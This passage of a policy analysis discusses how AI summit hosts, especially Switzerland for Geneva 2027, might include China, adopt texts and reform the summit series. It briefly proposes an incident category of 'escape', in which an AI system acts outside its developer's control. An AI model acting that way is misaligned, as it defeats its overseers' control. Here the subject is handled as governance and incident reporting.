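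None of this would satisfy someone who thinks democracies should not meet China about AI at all. Someone who applied that view consistently would also exclude Iran, Russia and Myanmar, which all endorsed the New Delhi text. Refusing to meet China would leave democracies with no say over the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, and it probably would not help anyone the Chinese state oppresses.

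### Candour among allies

There is little direct evidence on whether allies speak less frankly in front of China, because frank talks are usually private. Allies are almost certainly less frank in the main hall, where no minister will describe a weakness in their own country's defences with a Chinese delegation listening. But no minister would describe it to ninety other governments either, so China's presence reduces candour less at a large summit than at a small one.

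Allies can also keep meeting without China, as eleven of them did on Bletchley's restricted second day. For mixed groups, a host can use the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Tanner and colleagues wrote their briefing for a July 2026 dialogue that followed this rule.

Too many private meetings could make China feel excluded and take less part. Velasco and colleagues warn that this might happen if the summits relied heavily on the network of AI safety institutes. Russia gave a similar reason for leaving the nuclear summits. Allies could work out a test among themselves, then bring it to the full meeting as a draft that other governments could still change.

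### Three ways to adopt a text

A government's power to block a text depends on how the host adopts it, and governments other than China might also try to block one. On the first day of the Paris summit, the Times reported that the United States had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations, according to RUSI. The final text still mentioned the UN and the environment, and the United States refused to endorse it. In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios of the White House repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI, ThePrint reported, but his government endorsed the voluntary declaration.

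A host's main choices are to seek consensus, publish a chair's summary, or let willing governments sign an agreement that others may join later, like the "gift baskets" at the Nuclear Security Summits.

A definition of a serious AI incident, which the United States and China have yet to agree on for their own channel, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the Swiss proposed that it cover three kinds of event:

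- *harm*, where an AI system contributes to deaths or shuts down an essential service;
- *escape*, where a system acts outside its developer's control, even if it does no damage;
- *abuse*, where someone uses a system to violate people's rights on a large scale.

The EU would probably want all three, since the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. China would see the abuse clause as an invitation to criticise its police. The United States might resist the escape clause because American laboratories, which build most of the leading systems, would have to admit to failures that had hurt nobody. China might resist it for the same reason.

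Under consensus, each of them could remove the clause it disliked, and only the clause on harm would survive, perhaps limited to accidents that cross a border. Smaller governments could object too. If each of 90 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of blocking a clause, the clause would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40). With 16 governments, the chance would be about 85 per cent. But most small countries would not stand alone against everyone else, so the main danger is still an objection from a major power.

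All three clauses could stay in a chair's summary. A government could threaten to stay away or disown the summary afterwards, but it could not stop the Swiss from publishing it. But nobody would have promised to use the definition, so an official in Beijing or Washington could ignore it.

An opt-in agreement would also preserve all three clauses for the governments that joined. If the United States and China both stayed out, it would cover few of the companies most likely to have a serious incident. The Swiss could delay the agreement until both had joined, but this would again give each a veto.

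| Decision rule | Who could block the definition | What would probably survive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any participant | Harm, perhaps only across borders | Leaves out early signs of loss of control |
| Chair's summary | Nobody formally | All three clauses, as the host's view | Commits no government |
| Opt-in agreement | Nobody, though anyone can stay out | All three clauses, among those who join | May not cover American or Chinese developers |

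The Swiss could combine these rules. Everyone could adopt the harm clause by consensus, willing governments could sign up to the escape clause, and a chair's summary could record the dispute about abuse. The EU would have to accept a narrower common definition than its own, but it could keep the wider one in its law. This would give a warning system an initial definition to work with. China or the United States could accept the escape clause later, much as China did with the nuclear security pledge.

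The Swiss could also borrow some wording from the OECD. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said on a panel in New Delhi that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to develop now. He described work on a common framework for reporting incidents, which might one day lead to an international response centre. China does not belong to the OECD, so its officials are more likely to accept the framework's categories if they can propose changes to them.

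Voluntary definitions can have unexpected uses later. World Trade Organization rules require countries to prefer international standards to their own. Bucknall and colleagues write that China has used these rules to justify imposing on foreign companies standards that Chinese firms had promoted at the International Telecommunication Union. They regard such misuse as an exception, but the possibility is a good reason to send technical experts as well as diplomats to negotiate a definition.

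### Proposals to reform the summit series

Each new host now has to solve these problems again. In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues, a group led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, proposed a more permanent structure. The group was unusually mixed and included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, other Chinese experts and two people from Google DeepMind, though its members did not all agree with every recommendation. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues renewed four of the proposals because the summits had grown without becoming much better organised.

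Their main proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would discuss the most advanced AI, with the leading companies as observers. This resembles Bletchley's second day, but would include China. Many more countries would discuss AI's public benefits in Track 2, which follows the example of the Paris summit and its separate strands on subjects such as the future of work. The provisional list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the EU: the eleven participants in Rishi Sunak's restricted session, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

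A group of that size could discuss a definition line by line. But Brazil, Indonesia and every African country would be left in the less important track, although China has asked for developing countries to have more say. Switzerland is not on the Track 1 list either. Under the memo's rules, only Track 1 members could bid to host, so Switzerland could not have won the 2027 summit, even though the memo also recommends neutral venues. No summit has formally adopted the two tracks.

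(Diplomats also use "track 2" for unofficial meetings of experts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a series of these between Americans and Chinese, including one in Thailand in 2024. They are useful for trying out a definition before officials have to defend it.)

The second proposal is a small permanent secretariat, which staff from the host country would join for each summit. The model is the OECD's support for the G20, which is controversial, according to the memo. The permanent staff would keep records, help the next host and check whether governments and companies had kept their promises. Basing them at the OECD would be awkward because China is not a member, and a team in any one capital might favour its host.

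Governments have not created a secretariat, so other groups do parts of its job. After the Paris deadline, a civil society group published a tracker of the Seoul commitments. According to ITU, it showed that six companies had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track summit commitments and hold regular calls to prepare for 2027. These groups can embarrass a company, but they cannot put its failure on the ministers' agenda.

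The memo proposes that three successive hosts plan together, so that the subject doesn't change with each host. This copies the EU, where three successive holders of the Council presidency agree on an 18-month programme. A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year plan and set the agenda for advanced AI, and the host would choose the topics for Track 2. But hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produced, so one could still drop an inconvenient promise, as happened to the danger thresholds after Seoul.

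This proposal has made the most progress. The series has named hosts through 2028, as the memo proposed, and Switzerland worked closely with India on its preparations, according to BAKOM. When President Parmelin announced the Geneva summit, he said Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, Swissinfo reported. In October 2026 he called India a key partner for Geneva, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The three governments are evidently in touch but have not announced a common agenda.

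Finally, the memo recommends a technical meeting of the core group between summits. Experts and ministers would go through the latest scientific report, review earlier promises and prepare the next text. The memo names no model, but climate negotiators hold a similar meeting in Bonn each June, ahead of their main annual conference. The AI summits have no official equivalent, though AI Safety Connect, a private initiative, holds a gathering every six months, at the AI summits and during the UN General Assembly, with some closed sessions. A government can ignore what its experts hear there more easily than what its own minister hears at an official meeting.

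Of the four proposals, the technical meeting is probably the most valuable for including China. It would give officials from rival countries a regular place to discuss the safe topics in the table above, and security services could check lists of forbidden subjects in advance. It would also be the easiest place to leak information, so governments should start with definitions and reporting forms and leave tests of dangerous abilities for much later, if ever.

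### Plans for Geneva

The Swiss government has settled most of the practical arrangements for the June 2027 summit. It will be held at the Palexpo exhibition centre and bring together governments, international organisations, researchers, companies and civil society. According to BAKOM, the summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity "for all" and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Before then, organisations of all kinds, from ministries to charities, can take part in a series of events called "Road to Geneva".

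The Swiss government wants the summit to lead to lasting partnerships and joint approaches, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Rösti's department is leading the preparations with the foreign and economics ministries, and Fabiola Gianotti is the coordinator. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says they will have no influence over the agenda or political results.

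At a conference in Bern in September, Rösti said the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", means that business and research will mainly handle innovation while governments handle trust, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). This is close to the Oxford group's two tracks, but without a small core membership. Rösti also said that many questions about regulating AI are too big for one country. But he wanted above all to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, so people who think the summits have become trade fairs have reason to worry about this one too.

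By early December 2026 the Swiss had not published a list of invited governments or said whether some sessions would be closed. They also had not said whether the summit would produce a declaration, how participants would adopt it, or whether anyone would report on the promises from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. BAKOM says the plan is meant to leave room for new developments in AI. Flexibility makes more sense for the agenda than for the decision rule, because governments will negotiate differently if they know in advance that one objection cannot block the text.

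Switzerland also wants the summit to discuss how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI, La Télé reported. A meeting of only 16 participants would be too small for that. The Swiss could still hold a closed half-day session for the governments of countries with frontier developers, including China, and report its results to everyone else that afternoon. Gianotti's years at CERN should help her run a meeting of scientists from rival countries. However, CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, which would be appropriate for a definition of an incident but not for a test for biological weapons.

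France could hardly have changed the Paris statement once the EU's member states had approved it, so the Swiss hosts do not have until the summit itself to negotiate theirs. If they want China and the United States to help write a definition, they will need to send both governments a draft by early spring.
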